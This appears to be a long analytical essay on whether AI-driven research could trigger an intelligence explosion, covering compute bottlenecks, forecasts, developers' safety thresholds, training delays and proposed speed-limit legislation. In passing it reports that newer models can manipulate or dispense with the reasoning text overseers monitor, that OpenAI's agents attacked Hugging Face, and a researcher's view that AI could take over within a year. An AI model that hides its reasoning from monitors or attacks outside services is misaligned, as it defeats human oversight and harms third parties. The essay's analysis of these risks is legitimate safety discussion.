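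Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labor and chips replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew much larger over this period, and a realistic experiment on a larger model needs more chips. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was about zero, which would make extra researchers nearly useless without extra experiments.

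Both figures are uncertain. The study has only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate based on that number "could be badly wrong".

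Anthropic's acceleration is newer evidence, and Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that it rules out the strongest form of the objection, because labor seems to have sped up progress a great deal while computing power grew no faster than before. The table supports this argument. If AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and better methods normally supply half of progress, those methods must have improved 2.4 times as fast, which would be impossible with an elasticity of 0.5.

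However, an elasticity of 0.7 is still consistent with the evidence. It gives a speed-up of exactly 2.4 for an uplift of 10, and its ceiling of 5 would not yet have been obvious. Davidson has long thought this kind of later bottleneck the most plausible. METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as Mowshowitz points out.

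### Ways around a shortage of chips

More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Forethought adds that AI researchers with plenty of time could design each experiment more carefully, catch mistakes before it runs and stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

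Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, but a company may also use them to train a larger frontier model. Whitfill and Wu observe that the two effects then cancel out, because experiments near the frontier become larger too, and the company can run no more of them than before. Forethought's reply therefore relies mostly on using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, which works for some properties of a model but not all.

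Training time is another obstacle, since a frontier model can take months to train. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs and the rest to make models larger. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could cut a two-month run to three weeks and still allow ten times as much effective training. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

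Companies can also buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more computing power and data. Anthropic's sales of coding agents already help to pay for its hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. This feedback makes an intelligence explosion more likely than models with fixed hardware imply, but the explosion would probably be slower because factories and power lines take years to build.

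### Review, missed ideas and one-time gains

Human review already slows Anthropic's work because its engineers cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, so the company has Claude review every proposed change. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai service, bugs that human engineers had missed. Developers partly choose how much review limits them, since they can remove the bottleneck at any time by letting people review less, though the harm may show up only later.

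The supply of undiscovered ideas is harder to judge. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects plenty of such gains to remain. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) compares AI research with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems by being very persistent and connecting ideas from neighboring fields. Mathematicians want deeper understanding as well as proofs, but AI companies mainly want whatever works, so Patel thinks these abilities will be even more valuable to them. He also cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who believes people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If researchers overlooked an idea that big, they have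 probably overlooked many smaller ones. But connections are much easier to see in hindsight, and testing a new training method costs far more than checking a proof.

Some of the recent acceleration may also have come from one-time gains, such as a move to a larger class of model or a powerful new stage of training. In April 2026 Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research rather than AI assistance. dprkay's version of METR's graph suggests that progress since the jump to Mythos has run at only 1.6 times the old rate. If so, Cotra's method gives an uplift of just under 5 before the final adjustment, instead of 9.

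Davidson raises the related possibility that many new algorithms work only on models larger than any earlier ones. Even very clever researchers would then run out of new algorithms they could use if their number of chips stayed fixed.

Even if one-time gains explain the acceleration, it does not follow that the feedback loop is weak. Davidson divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, labor adds to the total research effort, and effort produces better AI. If AI did not supply much of the extra labor, then ordinary research produced more progress than expected, and the last link must be stronger than it seemed. Under either explanation, Davidson now considers an explosion more likely than before the METR report, but thinks it "could go either way".

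### Three futures and the current forecasts

Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, either because more computing power and data do not produce research judgment or because the world cannot build chips and power supplies fast enough. In the second, gains keep compounding while people still choose the research directions, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI designs its own successors, and progress depends only on computing power and how fast the AI finds better algorithms.

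Anthropic thinks the middle future is most likely. It doubts that progress will stall, because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve. This is weak evidence because, as the essay acknowledges, growth can look exponential until it starts to level off.

Many forecasts since METR's November report are closer to the last of these futures. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a company will have a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Roughly, a company has one when it would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, and Ege Erdil, who is more skeptical.

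| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
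| Erdil | About 20 percent chance of the same; median date for full automation 2040 |

Others are more alarmed than anyone in the table. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods draw on the same few figures from METR and Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some are simple extrapolations. Todd, for instance, extended Anthropic's data on the share of its research that Claude leads. A straight line through the figures for February and August 2026 reaches 100 percent in early 2028. But the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest, including those that need research taste.

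Lifland and colleagues' main model also did badly in its latest test. Less than three months before METR's report, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. When the team kept only the simulated futures that matched that speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher moved to February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median date was later than that. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

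A forecasting model that was so wrong about the present may also be wrong about 2027, in either direction. But recent errors have mostly been underestimates. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence from 2026 gives little support to people who dismiss the early dates because they think forecasters exaggerate.

### Measurements that could settle it

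The two sides disagree about measurable quantities. Tadepalli thinks the most useful one to measure is how fast frontier models are becoming more efficient at a fixed set of tasks. Knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

For people who think computing power is the limit, the most useful evidence would be how companies divide their chips between research and training. The companies know this split, but Whitfill and Wu had to guess it. Outsiders could also test a prediction from the table of elasticities if they had the data. If researchers' uplift rises from 10 to 100 while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then with an elasticity of 1, better methods should go from arriving about three times as fast as before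 AI to ten times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.7, they should go from about 2.4 times to only 3.7 times.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that current claims rest on weak data and poorly specified models, and that targeted experiments would do more to settle the matter. One reader replied that researchers should instead study what stops AI from doing the real tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning on the job.

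METR has begun to run experiments of this kind. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and they had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the uplift is still growing as fast as Cotra's argument requires. But the task has a clear score, so the results will not cover the parts of research where agents are weakest.

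The coming year will also test the forecasts. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If people are still directing the research at Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2027, the shortest timelines will have been wrong, but Patel's 2030 date could still be right.

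## Whether developers could hold back

Developers may have another year of faster research before anyone knows how strongly the speed-up compounds. They could hold back before then by training models less on coding, limiting how they use coding agents in their own research, slowing the training of new models, or telling outsiders more about their pace. Each option addresses a different premise of the critics' argument and has different drawbacks.

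### Four kinds of restraint

Putting less effort into coding would address the complaint that a developer has chosen to train the abilities most useful for AI research. It would probably also be the most expensive way to hold back. Claude Code alone supplied about 22 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in July 2026, and its customers could soon find a nearly equal agent elsewhere. The developer's models would also be less useful for repairing security flaws, and they would still gain some coding skill as their general ability grew. All three companies have been putting more effort into coding.

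A developer could instead keep selling coding agents but restrict what its own researchers do with them. This targets the way better coding agents are thought to speed up progress in every other ability, and it doesn't restrict existing sales. But the developer's research would slow, and it might lose the technical lead that lets it charge more. The limit is also hard to define. Lifland quotes Amodei's observation that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. Hardly anyone wants to ban that, so a rule would have to distinguish such uses from having models build their own successors without people.

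Slower training would give safety researchers and legislatures the extra time that critics of the pace want. How much a developer would lose by slowing down depends on how close its competitors are. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would give up almost half its lead by waiting six weeks. It would also have to keep paying for its chips, though it could use them to serve customers or run experiments while it waits.

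A developer can answer the charge of secrecy by disclosing more about its research. Publishing takes little effort, but the details could help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's assessment. Publishing everything could therefore inform the public but also speed up the whole field. A company can avoid most of this problem by publishing how fast its research is moving without revealing its methods, but then outsiders have to trust the figure or whoever checked it.

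### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a written policy on what to do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company could reach it. Anthropic could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or its models could progress as much in one year as they otherwise would in two.

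The doubling refers to the pace of AI progress, not to each researcher's output. Cotra estimates that output would have to rise roughly tenfold to double the pace. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help, which makes it harder to mistake an unusually good year for the effect of automation. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

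Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so the continuing dispute over causes cannot by itself keep the company below the threshold. That is a sensible standard for a warning, since proving the cause might take years.

Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in the public version of its August 2026 risk report. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

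METR reviewed both versions and published its conclusions on November 5. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might have crossed METR's "early warning threshold" by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report, which is practically two, so "less than a factor of 2" was accurate but suggested a margin that Anthropic did not have.

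Anthropic's position then changed over about two weeks, mostly in documents for investors. On October 26 it warned in its S-1 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), published on November 9, it wrote that the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

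The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about a trend. Zinner points out an advantage of letting the company act on its expectations, which is that benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or state how much acceleration it expected, and it redacted some of its forecasts. Zinner also found no announcement in the company's newsroom.

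Meeting the threshold leads Anthropic to watch its research more closely but does not oblige it to slow down. The company plans to record all its critical development work, use AI to look for dangerous behavior by employees or models, test its models' alignment more systematically, and submit its risk reports to outside review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

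### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

OpenAI's most serious threshold was higher, at least in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reached the "critical" level for self-improvement if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI produce new generations of models in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model reached the "high" level if it helped OpenAI as much as giving every researcher there a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

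The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined two capability levels for AI research. A model reached one if its use had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It reached the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The company revises the framework, and later versions may define these levels differently.

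Under those versions, a company whose progress had tripled because of AI would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not reached OpenAI's critical level. Under Google's policy, the result would depend on what "substantially" means. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that on November 29 Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. Because the policy gives no number, outsiders cannot tell whether such a leap would count.

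Reaching the top risk level doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market either. Kahn reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The company tightened its internal security when it saw early evidence that the model could hack, and began releasing it in September 2026.

### From warnings to delays

OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the whole industry should be ready to slow down. Developers often check for misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but the newest models can manipulate that text or do without it. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough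 to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Pachocki, who runs OpenAI's research, hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established," and wanted governments and outside auditors to enforce the companies' safety policies. His statement did not commit OpenAI to any particular delay. On the same day, OpenAI reported strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

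Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* later that month. He says he changed course because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly through AI's help in building the next generation, and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. The essay proposes three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

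Anthropic went further on November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

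Constantin reports that Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, which delayed some launches. Withholding the models costs revenue and protects the public from misuse, but it does not slow research while the company's own staff can use them. It also widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what outsiders can see.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of its most senior capability leads, from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others. These moves may matter as much as the delay, because they help safety research keep up.

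### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of these measures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would arrive. The table also includes the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers apply the wait to every new model from now on.

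| Measure | What it delays | Median delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
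| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delay is only six weeks because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and agents can keep looking for better methods until January, and the postponed training run can then use what they find. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay. The model also predicted the pace of 2026 badly, so these numbers are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

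A waiting period acts directly on the feedback loop, since it keeps the newest model out of the research that produces the next one. Suppose that new models arrive steadily and that their usefulness to researchers doubles every D days. After a wait of L days, researchers have a model whose usefulness is

share = 2^(−L/D)

of the newest one's. If usefulness doubles every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves researchers with 92 percent of the help they could have had, and a 60-day wait leaves 71 percent. If it doubles every 30 days, the shares fall to 72 percent and 25 percent.

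A fixed wait therefore slows research more when AI is improving faster. This fits Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop," a reference to the rods that keep a nuclear reaction under control. At the present pace, though, a 14-day wait slows research very little, because researchers can keep using a model that is only slightly worse.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Even if six more generations of Claude remain before the most dangerous point, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

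The comparison is fair if the aim is enough time to solve alignment. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two, and neither of Anthropic's measures comes close to that. Lifland still sees some value in practicing a waiting period before a longer one is needed. Anthropic will at least learn which tasks staff cannot easily do with an older model, and how hard it is to keep the new model out of research.

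### The argument against slowing alone

The usual defense of such small steps is that a company slowing down alone would fall behind and achieve little. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. One signatory added that a badly designed slowdown could make things worse.

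In its simplest form, the argument can be written as

time gained = the smaller of d and g

where d is how long the leader waits and g is how far behind the next developer is. If a company with a three-month lead waits for six months, a rival reaches its old position after three, and the most advanced model in the world arrives only three months later than it would have. The company has then lost its lead and its influence over how others use theirs.

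*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By the same formula, a single company could gain a few months at most, and an agreement among all the American companies could gain perhaps 6 to 12. Even 12 months is only the low end of the year or two that Amodei wanted, and gaining more would require Chinese developers to slow down as well.

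Anthropic's willingness to do much more therefore depends on other developers holding back too, and on someone being able to verify that they do. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He also warns that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

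Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. To check compliance, an evaluator would need to know how a company divides its chips between research and other uses. Verifying this could be difficult, as Anthropic showed when it dropped a similar check partway through METR's investigation.

Critics of the competition argument reply that rivals' progress partly depends on the leader. If the leader speeds up everyone else, as Amodei concedes, then a leader that slows down should slow its rivals somewhat too, and the formula above underestimates the time gained, though nobody has measured by how much. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully than from first place, so they disagree about how much influence a company loses by giving up the lead.

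Lifland wants many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore use an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would support resuming work as slowly as possible without losing to China. So even a strong supporter of a pause accepts the competition argument as a last resort, and the dispute is about whether to use it before anyone has seriously tried to reach a deal. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

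Another objection is that Anthropic should not be the one to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect that lead. This conflict of interest does not make the proposal wrong, and Sam Altman, whose company was behind, also responded favorably to it. But the conflict is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set and check the limits.

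### A speed limit in law

By November Amodei was asking Congress for such limits. The essay proposes legislation that would let the government block the training or internal use of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would also let an agency substantially lengthen the 60-to-90-day waiting period. This position is much stronger than the one Anthropic seemed to hold six weeks earlier, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

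The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI progress. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models improve or on the inputs used to build them. Those inputs could include computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

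The bill would solve part of the competition problem, because the same limits could apply to every American developer at once, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Timing is a larger problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the limits on pace would probably not have applied until June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
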